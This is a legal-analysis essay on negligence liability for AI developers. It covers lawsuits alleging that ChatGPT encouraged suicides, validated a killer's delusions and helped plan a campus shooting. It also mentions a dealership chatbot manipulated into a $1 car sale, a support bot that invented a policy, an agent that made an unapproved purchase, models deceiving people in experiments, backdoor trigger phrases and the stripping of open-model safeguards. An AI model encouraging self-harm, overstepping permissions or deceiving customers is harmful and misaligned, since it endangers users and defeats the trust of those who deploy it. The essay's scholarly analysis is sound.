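The plaintiffs' accounts of these cases are unproven allegations. Matt and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, they also allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

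In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' amended complaint, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards.

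The second case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. First County Bank, acting for the mother's estate, sued in San Francisco that December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated Soelberg's delusion that she was plotting against him. The bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. Ramakrishnan reports that in every such case he found, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

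The Florida State University suits concern a shooting that killed two people in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued in a Florida federal court in May 2026. Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, reports the family's claim that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT and that it told him how to operate his weapons and when the campus would be busiest. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. An injured survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

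OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these suits. It first argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it added that it is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on 25 November Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved to dismiss those too. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so denying the motion would not establish what ChatGPT did.

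Three more suits were filed in San Francisco in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed them, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib died by suicide after ChatGPT led him through philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. The group expects the cases to join a coordinated California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Responding to similar suits in November 2025, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

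### Duty when the user does the harm

The general duty to take reasonable care against physical injury has exceptions, many of which protect people who sell ordinary goods. For example, courts are wary of letting juries decide case by case whether a gun shop should have screened a customer better, even though some adults who buy guns will use them for crime. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that developers should be liable only for specific applications, not for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers owe no duty of care regarding misuse indefensible, though he accepts that courts may need to limit the developers' duty.

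Whether a developer owed a duty of care depends heavily on how the plaintiff describes the wrong. The law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In arguing that it had no duty to warn, OpenAI treats the Florida suits as claims that it failed to prevent someone else's crime, and the *Tarasoff* exception is harder to apply to a chatbot company than to a therapist. The families would do better to argue that OpenAI's own conduct made the attack more likely, because the general duty of reasonable care then applies unless the judge makes an exception.

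In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that an organisation that keeps anthrax must take care to prevent others from stealing it and using it to kill. The ruling would help people harmed after a developer let thieves take the weights of a model able to assist with biological weapons. It helps the Florida families less, because anthrax has very few innocent uses, while people have many innocent reasons to ask when a campus is busy.

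What the developer knew about the particular user also matters. Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued OpenAI. Gold reports that staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, and that Altman apologised for not alerting the authorities. An internal flag is much stronger evidence of foresight than a conversation that no one at the company had read.

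Without such a warning, foreseeability depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, wants courts to describe it broadly when a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, because developers know that such failures happen even if they cannot predict the next one. Under that approach, suicide is easily foreseeable. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.35 million people if there are 900 million weekly users.

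But if foreseeability in this broad sense were enough, a developer would be liable for almost any crime committed with its model's help. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer could foresee that some users would use their new skills to steal, but so could any college that teaches programming. A court therefore needs something more, such as a capability with few innocent uses, a user who has revealed a plan, or a model that encourages the user to go ahead.

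Even when a duty is established, a developer can argue that the user's act was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. Courts traditionally treated crime and suicide as superseding causes. The usual answer, which the Restatement gives for crime, is that the act does not excuse a defendant who was careless because of the danger of that very act. If OpenAI was careless because it failed to protect suicidal teenagers, a teenager's suicide can hardly relieve it of liability. California bars developers from blaming an AI's autonomy but not from blaming the user, so they will continue to make this argument.

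A ruling that the developer owed no duty would stop a whole category of cases before they reach a jury. Ramakrishnan thinks judges should often use such rulings to screen out misuse claims, so that developers don't make models refuse harmless questions for fear of being sued. He would still allow a suit where a model gave a suicidal user dangerous information and the developer had not used readily available monitoring. This approach also seems better for the Florida cases, where a judge could dismiss the claim based on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions and keep the claim that OpenAI ignored clear signs of a planned attack.

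### Reasonable care where safety methods are unsettled

There is no agreed list of tests that a general-purpose model should pass before release. Fathom, a policy group that promotes its own scheme for verifying AI systems, worries that jurors will have to decide years later which tests were reasonable in a messy young field. By then, it argues, the methods will have changed so much that developers will learn little from the verdict.

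Courts already judge difficult technical decisions, and frontier developers publish a good deal of evidence about their own. One example is the system card, a report issued with a model that describes its tests and known risks. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on a published safety scorecard that GPT-4o passed. The scorecard is useful evidence that OpenAI tested for the relevant danger, but how useful depends on whether the tests resembled real use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, so a pass on short exchanges would be weak evidence that the model was safe for a teenager who talked to ChatGPT for months.

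The same documents can help a plaintiff. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models could do so. After such a report, a developer could not easily argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable.

Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to particular tests and safeguards. If a company promises a test and then skips it to meet a launch date, a jury may well conclude that the company thought the test was necessary. But a framework is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company could still be negligent after keeping all its promises if they were modest, and breaking an unusually strict promise does not necessarily make a company negligent.

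What a developer's rivals do is also evidence, as it was in the case of the tugs without radios. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer questions on some dangerous topics. OpenAI lets users verify their identity to gain access to its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. Several developers now monitor conversations for signs of distress. These examples show that the precautions are practicable, but there are too few frontier developers to have established much of an industry custom.

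OpenAI added safeguards for teenagers and users in distress in the summer of 2025, and parents can now receive alerts. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. But the plaintiff can usually use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies this.

Monitoring users' conversations shows how hard it can be to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If one in ten million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were planning an attack, there would be 90 attackers. An automatic detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would flag 72 attackers and about 900,000 innocent people each week. At five minutes a conversation, OpenAI would need nearly 1,900 full-time reviewers, who would read about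 12,500 innocent people's private conversations for each attacker flagged.

A narrower detector might wrongly flag only one user in a million. Two reviewers could read the resulting 900 conversations a week, so cost would not excuse leaving the detector out, even if it caught only a quarter of the attackers. The issue in the Florida suits would then be whether Ikner's messages were explicit enough for such a detector to flag. The complaint asserts that they would have alerted "any thinking human", according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). Jurors who know what happened afterwards will find it easy to agree, so they also need to hear how many harmless conversations looked similar.

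When no available precaution would make a model safe enough, a plaintiff can argue that the developer was careless to release it at all. Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan uses the case to show that "we could not have prevented it" is a poor defence for a developer that knew of a serious remaining risk. But few drugs are too harmful for everyone, and a plaintiff would find it difficult to show that a general-purpose model's risks outweighed its benefits to millions of harmless users.

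### Whether the user would have done it anyway

OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave the accused Florida shooter facts that anyone could find in public sources. This argument is relevant to causation as well as duty. If a refusal would only have led him to look up the campus's busiest times elsewhere and go ahead, ChatGPT's answer did not cause the deaths in the sense the law normally requires.

The argument can be put as a formula. Let *p₀* be the chance that an attacker succeeds with search engines and other models, and *p₁* the chance with the defendant's model as well. For an attacker who succeeded, the probability that the model made the difference is

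(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model raises the chance of success from 4% to 6%, the result is one third. Two of every three successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so a victim with no other evidence loses. The result exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the attacker's chances. It can also change when the developer's behavior doesn't. Once a rival releases an equally helpful model, *p₀* rises to 6% and the result falls to zero, because the defendant's model no longer makes a difference.

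Every developer could escape liability by arguing that the attacker would have got the same help from another developer's chatbot. American law makes an exception to the usual causation test when two causes combine and either would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. That exception does not obviously extend to a rival's chatbot that the attacker never used. Courts might reasonably refuse to let one careless company rely on the hypothetical carelessness of another, but that would be a new rule.

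The defence that information was available elsewhere is weaker when the complaint is about encouragement. A search engine can supply facts about guns, but it does not spend months agreeing with a man that his mother is plotting against him. The Florida families allege that the chatbot encouraged the gunman as well as informing him, and they will need to show that the encouragement affected what he did.

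In a suicide case, the other possible cause is usually the user's mental health. The Habib family's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If they can prove this, OpenAI will have fewer alternative explanations than it has in *Raine*. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. The standard of proof is lower in a civil suit, but he still has to prove both that she poisoned him and that the chatbot's help mattered.

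Plaintiffs must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o for longer, the Raines have to show that longer testing would have found the problem and led to a change that would have saved their son. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, argues that this kind of causation may be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

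Courts sometimes find that negligence caused an injury without direct proof that due care would have prevented it. When a company fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the captain did not turn back to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still held the shipowner liable in full. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

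Calabresi's rule would help a family that showed OpenAI had skipped testing how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users. But over a million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent, and some of them will die however it responds. A court that applied the rule loosely would make OpenAI pay for deaths it did not cause. The transcript should therefore carry a lot of weight, because a jury can more safely infer causation from months of encouragement than from one poor answer.

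In a cyberattack there may be no transcript, and the victim may not know which company's model the attacker used. Lior suggests market-share liability, which divides the damages among manufacturers according to their sales. California's courts adopted it for DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it years earlier, because it was often impossible to tell which company had made the pills. Courts have been reluctant to extend it beyond that drug. DES was essentially the same whoever made it, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards, and those differences are central to a negligence case.

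### Losses that negligence law does not cover

Even when carelessness and causation are clear, negligence law can leave what Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". Suppose a frontier developer does not test whether its model will commit fraud, and a sales agent built on the model deliberately lies to a buyer, who loses $8,000. She has no physical injury, so ordinary negligence law gives her no claim against the developer.

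Negligence law has long denied recovery for purely financial losses when the parties had no special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared, and New York's highest court rejected its negligence claim on that ground. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving share tips. If a listener buys on the parrot's advice and loses money, the trader owes nothing. Current negligence law has no way to distinguish this case from one in which an AI agent cheats someone, though most people would think the two quite different.

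The law also recognises a duty to avoid causing emotional injury in only a few situations, such as when a parent sees a child killed. These would not cover a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to her sexually. In 2011 a New Jersey court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians had no duty to protect them from emotional distress. Hill and Works could face this obstacle if a court classed their psychosis as purely emotional harm. Negligence law has a similar gap for careless confinement, as when a shop's security agent locks in an innocent customer.

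A general duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm would go much too far. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said they felt as if a friend had died, and such a duty might have let them sue. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a narrower duty to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it. The defrauded buyer would have to show that the agent's conduct met every element of fraud, including that she reasonably relied on the lie, and that the developer had been careless in letting it happen.

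He offers four reasons for courts to adopt this duty. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating as a result. Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind common views of right and wrong, as they did for invasion of privacy. Courts are also more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend on the defendant's care. Finally, the developer made the agent that committed the wrong, which goes further than giving a wrongdoer an opportunity.

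The last reason is the strongest. The first is weaker because the buyer has probably never heard of the promises and did not rely on them. Ramakrishnan also finds support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for failing to supervise the employee who committed the fraud. But the court relied on signs that this particular employee was likely to commit fraud. A developer that knows only that models sometimes deceive people in experiments has less warning. If its own tests showed the model lying to customers, however, it would be in much the same position as the bank.

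The new duty would not help a buyer if the sales agent invented a figure for a car's mileage and stated it sincerely, because a human seller who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of fraud. Applying this distinction to an AI agent requires the court to decide whether the false statement was a lie. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Even so, the lawyers may have to argue about the model's reasoning, an expensive inquiry that negligence claims don't normally require.

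He is less certain about other extensions. An agent might repeatedly enter a company's database without damaging anything, but force the company to spend heavily on investigating. This could violate the federal computer-crime statute if a person did it, but tort law currently offers no remedy. Or a customer-service agent might make an offer that the company using it never authorised, which wrongs the customer under contract law. Each extension would give more victims a remedy, but would also make liability harder for developers and their insurers to predict.

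Lior would close much of the gap by treating developers or users as the AI agent's employer, liable for its wrongs even if they were careful themselves. Ramakrishnan objects that this focuses on the wrong party's conduct. In his example, a user tells one of a company's models that she is suicidal, and a week later a different model, without access to that conversation, gives her dangerous information. The second model did nothing unreasonable, but the company may have been careless in not connecting the two conversations.

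### Letting a malfunction take the case to a jury

The second gap is the cost of proving breach, which Ramakrishnan fears may deter victims from suing even when the evidence exists. Few people understand frontier models well enough to testify. Many of those who do used to work for the developers, and they may still own shares in them or need their cooperation to do research.

Ramakrishnan's solution builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets a jury infer negligence from an accident alone if accidents of that kind usually result from negligence, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a plaintiff who shows that an AI model clearly malfunctioned take her case to the jury with no other evidence of breach. The jury could still decide that the developer was careful. In a stronger version, the developer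 would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

Courts could define a malfunction in several ways:

- the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it
- it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or the public
- it behaved contrary to its developer's own specific intentions.

He would also accept leaving "malfunction" undefined at first, as courts largely did with "defect" in early products liability cases. He thinks that, on any of these definitions, a chatbot has malfunctioned if it urges a user to kill himself or confirms a psychotic man's belief that his family want him dead. If the allegations in *Raine* and the Soelberg suit are true, both cases could therefore reach a jury on breach without expert testimony.

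The inference is weaker than it is for the sponge because these models operate at such a large scale. Suppose that even the most careful training leaves one dangerous conversation in every 100 million, and users hold ten billion conversations a year. A careful developer would then have 100 such failures a year, and a developer with ten times the failure rate would have 1,000. In each case the victim could show a clear malfunction, so a jury could not tell from one transcript whether the developer had been careful.

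This objection does not defeat the proposal, because the developer, unlike the victim, can count its failures. It makes sense to require the developer to produce those records. But a judge should tell the jury that it may infer carelessness but does not have to, and should let the developer respond with evidence of its overall failure rate. Otherwise the doctrine would in practice make developers pay for every serious malfunction, including those that reasonable care could not have prevented.

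It can be hard to say whether wrong medical advice is a malfunction. If a model invents a drug that does not exist, the error is obvious and the doctrine should apply. But a model might tell a patient with chest pain that she probably has indigestion, which is plausible but wrong, and she might then die of a heart attack. Careful doctors sometimes make that mistake too. Ramakrishnan would not treat a plausible error as a malfunction, so her family would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. They would not need his new duty of care, because the injury is physical.

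A jury may need an expert to say whether the diagnosis was plausible. If the patient had also mentioned pain in her left arm and sweating, a cardiologist might call the answer indefensible. The family would have to pay for that opinion, although a cardiologist is easier to find than an independent expert on training language models. Comparing the model's error rate with doctors' error rate may not settle the question, because if most doctors come to rely on the same model, their error rate will reflect the model's.

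The same words can also be a malfunction or a good answer depending on context. Ramakrishnan describes a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability and asks how it would respond to a depressed person. The model gives him information that he later uses to kill himself. It is hard to call this a malfunction, because the model answered a legitimate question. It would be easier to call it one if he had spent the previous week telling the model that he wanted to die.

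The Florida suits may benefit least from the doctrine. Telling someone when a building is busy is not a crime without criminal intent, and most people would expect a chatbot to answer that question. To use the doctrine, the families would have to show that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, or that it violated a clear safety expectation by failing to react to what Ikner had told it. If they can show neither, they will need ordinary evidence of breach: what OpenAI's monitoring could detect in April 2025, what that monitoring cost, and why these conversations did not trigger it.

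## Dividing responsibility between the application and the model

Suppose the frontier developer behind the clinic assistant releases a new version of its model that sometimes overlooks a decimal comma, so a prescription for "1,0 mg" becomes an instruction to take 10 mg. The developer's tests had revealed the problem, but its release notes did not mention it. The application firm did not rerun its own tests after the update and had never built an automatic check. A clinician approved the draft without comparing it with the prescription. The patient suffers $1 million in harm.

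American juries handle such cases through comparative fault, dividing responsibility among the careless parties by percentage. If the victim was careless too, her percentage reduces her damages, and in many states she recovers nothing if she was mostly to blame. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient who does not know that her hospital uses AI. The driver might well receive a share of the fault, but it is hard to see how the patient could.

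Juries have no formula for the percentages. They consider how careless each party was and how directly its conduct led to the injury. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on dividing liability for injuries that involve AI tools. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on older cases about suppliers of parts and raw materials. Its factors include each party's expertise, the stage at which precautions would be most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use. A court can apply them by asking where the failure began, who knew of the weakness, and who could have caught it most cheaply.

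### Where the failure began and who could have stopped it

An expert can often locate the failure by experiment. She takes the prescription from the application's logs and sends it to the model without the application's instructions or tools. If the model still writes 10 mg, the weakness is in the model. If the error appears only when the firm's system prompt tells the model to simplify punctuation, the integration is at fault. If the clinician pasted in another patient's prescription, the problem was how the application was used. The expert has to repeat the test many times because a model's answers vary. She can't run it if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

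Real incidents are harder to attribute to either the application or the model. In December 2023 users got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to agree to sell a $70,000 car for $1. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) explains that the chatbot was close to unfiltered ChatGPT, with very little customisation for selling cars. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told customers that they could use only one device per subscription, a policy that did not exist. Many customers cancelled. The chatbot had answered under the name "Sam", and Cursor later promised to label its AI replies.

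Both failures began with a weakness in the model, since language models are easy to manipulate and sometimes invent facts. But these weaknesses were well known by then, and the businesses could have limited the damage by restricting what the chatbots discussed or telling customers they were talking to a machine. Most of the fault therefore seems to lie with the applications.

The answer changes if only the developer knew about the problem with decimal commas. A developer that keeps the test result to itself deserves a larger share of the fault, because its customers cannot guard against a new problem they do not know about. If it warns them, they have a chance to adapt, and a firm that ignores the warning deserves a larger share. An application firm that notices the error in its logs should likewise fix its product before another patient is hurt.

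Which party can test for a weakness more cheaply depends on how many applications share it. Suppose a test for decimal commas would cost each application firm $5,000 but would cost the developer $100,000, because the developer's test has to cover many languages and document formats. Once more than 20 applications need the test, it is cheaper for the developer to run it. A check that suits only one product is cheaper for the application firm. The dosage firm can compare drafts with prescriptions for $20,000 a year, whereas the developer would have to design a different check for every kind of document its customers process.

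A party can be negligent even if another could have prevented the harm at lower cost. If the $20,000 check was worth its cost given what the application firm knew, the firm was careless to omit it, even if the developer should also have fixed the model. The jury can account for the difference in cost when it assigns each party a percentage of responsibility.

### The maker of a sound part

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI, because most products contain parts from other companies. Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a part is not normally liable for injuries caused by the finished product. It is liable if a defect in the part caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product defective.

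The Supreme Court of California's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) concerned a closely related limit on liability. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967. The work released asbestos dust, and he developed a fatal cancer nearly 40 years later. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied valves and pumps for the ship at least 20 years before he came aboard. Other companies had made the insulation and replacement seals that produced the dust, but the family argued that Crane and Warren could foresee that the Navy would use asbestos with their equipment.

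The court held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, even for foreseeable harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. Crane and Warren met neither condition. The Navy's specifications called for asbestos, but the pumps and valves could work without it. The court said there might be a stronger argument against a manufacturer whose product could operate only with a defective part, but did not decide the point.

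*O'Neil* would help a frontier developer if the harmful element came from someone else. If the clinic's drug database listed the wrong strength and the model copied it correctly, the developer would be in much the same position as Crane. But the decimal-comma error came from the model. *Beating the component parts defense* (Veen and Vallejo, 2009) describes a California case in which the airbag supplier Autoliv argued that the usual test for a defective design did not apply to component makers. The court disagreed because the alleged defect was in the component. Autoliv had offered no evidence that the part's benefits outweighed its risks.

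Deciding when a general-purpose model is defective is harder. A model that gets one dose in 100,000 wrong may be the best available, and a customer who knows the error rate can add a check. Treating every error as a defect would make the developer liable for its customers' failure to take precautions, while treating no error as a defect would let it always claim to have supplied a sound part. A reasonable compromise would be to call a model defective if it performed worse than the developer had led its customers to expect. The new version is defective under this test if the old one read decimal commas correctly and the developer announced no change.

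The exception for substantial participation might apply if the developer's engineers helped design the dosage assistant and advised the firm that it did not need human review. Publishing general instructions for software developers would be much weaker evidence of participation. AI Laws reports that the plaintiff in *Garcia* also sued Google as the maker of a component of Character.AI's app.

### Andrew Ng's case for exempting base models

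Ng defended his view that liability belongs with applications in Time in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed liability on developers of the largest models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so Ng thinks lawmakers should regulate the blender rather than the motor. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, adds that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak for most purposes.

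The comparison works well for dangers that depend on the setting. The same model output may be harmless in a pharmacology lesson and deadly on a medicine label, and the application firm chooses between those uses. But a motor maker can still be liable under the component-parts doctrine if its motor overheats because of bad insulation and sets a blender on fire. Ng's analogy therefore supports limiting the model developer's liability, but it doesn't support the exemption he wants.

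The analogy also depends on the application firm being able to inspect what it buys. A blender company can run a motor for a week and measure its temperature, but a firm of ten people cannot search a model's training data for malicious examples that make the model misbehave when it encounters a rare phrase. Even if the firm found such a flaw, it could block the phrase in its own product but couldn't repair the model for anyone else. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover, understand and reduce the new risks of their models, and that much of this reliance is unavoidable. An exemption would remove liability from the only companies able to do some of that work. When a criminal uses a model directly, there would also be no application developer to sue in their place.

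Ng replies that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for all misuse, but a much weaker one to negligence liability, which requires only reasonable precautions. The exemption would also protect a developer that knew about the decimal-comma error, could have fixed it cheaply, and released the model anyway.

### When an application firm takes over the developer's role

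An application firm takes on more of the developer's responsibilities as it changes more of the model's behaviour. If the dosage firm fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old instructions to match the clinics' style, it has to check that the model still copies doses correctly, but it does not become responsible for everything the model learned before. If the firm instead trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, it has replaced the developer's decision about safeguards with its own. It should bear most or all of the developer's share for harm that the original safeguards would have prevented.

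The expert can use the same experiment here, sending the same request to the original model and the altered one. If only the altered model gives the dangerous answer, the alteration probably caused the failure. If both give it, the original developer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming fine-tuning that made no difference.

The original developer of an open-weight model may still be partly responsible after someone else removes the safeguards. Ng concedes that there is no known defence against fine-tuning that strips safety training from open models. He offers this as a reason not to blame developers, but it also makes the removal foreseeable to them. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous capability cannot reasonably rely on safeguards that anyone can remove. A court would have to consider whether the developer should have left dangerous material out of the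 training data or kept the weights private. If the model has no such capability, the developer has a much stronger argument that the firm that altered it should pay.

Legislators need a clearer boundary than courts do, because a court can assign a firm a larger percentage of the responsibility when it made more of the decisions that led to the injury. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, an early version of SB 1047 let a company alter another company's model indefinitely without a transfer of liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, classes a company that integrates a frontier model as a deployer and one that fine-tunes a model for resale as a distributor. A statute could also exempt some downstream firms altogether.

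### Who pays when one firm runs out of money

For simplicity, suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the application firm, 30% to the model developer and none to the clinic. The patient has lost $1 million, so the application firm's share is $700,000 and the developer's is $300,000. But the application firm can pay only $100,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The patient collects $100,000 from the application firm and $300,000 from the developer, and does not recover the other $600,000. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full amount from either defendant, so the developer pays the remaining $900,000 and she recovers everything.

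A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution. The developer has overpaid by $600,000 and is entitled to recover it from the application firm, but the firm has nothing left. Both rules accept the jury's percentages but differ over who bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay.

Most states have limited joint liability. Some apply it only to defendants above a certain level of fault, often around 50%. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss is economic and $400,000 is pain and suffering, the developer, at 30% fault, could owe all of the economic loss and $120,000 for pain and suffering, or $720,000 in total.

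| Rule | Application firm pays | Developer pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixed rule* | $100,000 | $720,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

*If the application firm's payment goes towards its share of the pain and suffering.

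The case for joint liability is that the patient did nothing wrong and did not choose the application firm, whereas the developer was careless and accepted the firm as a customer. The developer can reply that it should not have to pay 90% of the damages for 30% of the fault, and that it would become an attractive defendant whenever a small customer fails. Something similar happened in asbestos litigation. According to commentators cited by the court in *O'Neil*, plaintiffs turned to "ever-more peripheral defendants", such as makers of pumps and valves, after Johns Manville and other large suppliers went bankrupt. A developer with 2% of the fault has a stronger complaint than one with 30%, which is one reason to require a minimum share of fault for joint liability.

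A settlement can also change what the developer owes. If the application firm settles for its $100,000 before trial, some states subtract that amount from the judgment, so the developer owes up to $900,000 where joint liability applies. Others subtract the application firm's percentage of fault, so the developer owes only $300,000. A patient in the second group of states has reason to be wary of accepting a small settlement from the party most at fault.

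Florida shows how much the rule matters in an AI case. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Haykel calls this the first such finding by an American jury. The jury put about a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Because Florida has largely abolished joint liability, Tesla was responsible for only about a third of the compensation, though the jury added punitive damages. The families suing OpenAI over the university shooting may avoid this kind of reduction, because in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) Florida's supreme court refused to let businesses with careless security reduce their liability by assigning fault to a gunman.

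### What the providers' contracts say

The contract between the two firms can change how they share the liability a jury has divided between them. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 makes business customers solely responsible for checking whether the output is accurate and suitable for their purpose. OpenAI promises to indemnify customers, or cover their liabilities and legal costs, against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, but not against claims for a patient's injury. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications.

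The agreement also limits each side's total liability under it to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the indemnities. If the dosage firm bought its model on these terms for $2,000 a month, it could normally recover no more than $24,000 under the contract for losses from the faulty update. But if the developer paid the patient $300,000, the developer could ask the dosage firm for the whole sum, because the limit does not apply to the customer's indemnity. On paper, the dosage firm would then bear nearly all of the loss, although it was 70% at fault.

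The developer may be unable to collect on the indemnity. Many American courts won't read a general indemnity clause as covering the protected company's own negligence unless the wording clearly does so. The dosage firm has also paid the patient everything it had, so the indemnity is worth little unless an insurer backs it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November, extend the intellectual-property indemnity to the model's output. Customers lose this protection if they disable the relevant safety features, modify the output or combine it with other companies' products. The terms state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and they make users responsible for the actions of OpenAI's agents. In February 2025 its Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite OpenAI's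 safeguard against unapproved purchases. Under the new wording, OpenAI could argue that such a purchase is the user's responsibility.

Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 also contain mutual indemnities for intellectual-property claims, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. Larger customers may be able to negotiate better terms than a ten-person firm that accepts the standard ones.

### Dean Ball's case for contracts

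Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that contracts are the best way for companies that deal with each other to divide foreseeable losses. Under his proposal, AI systems acting for each side would estimate the risk of a particular use and negotiate the terms. A florist might get a generous indemnity from the AI company, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk itself. In return for taking part, AI companies would receive a shield against tort claims.

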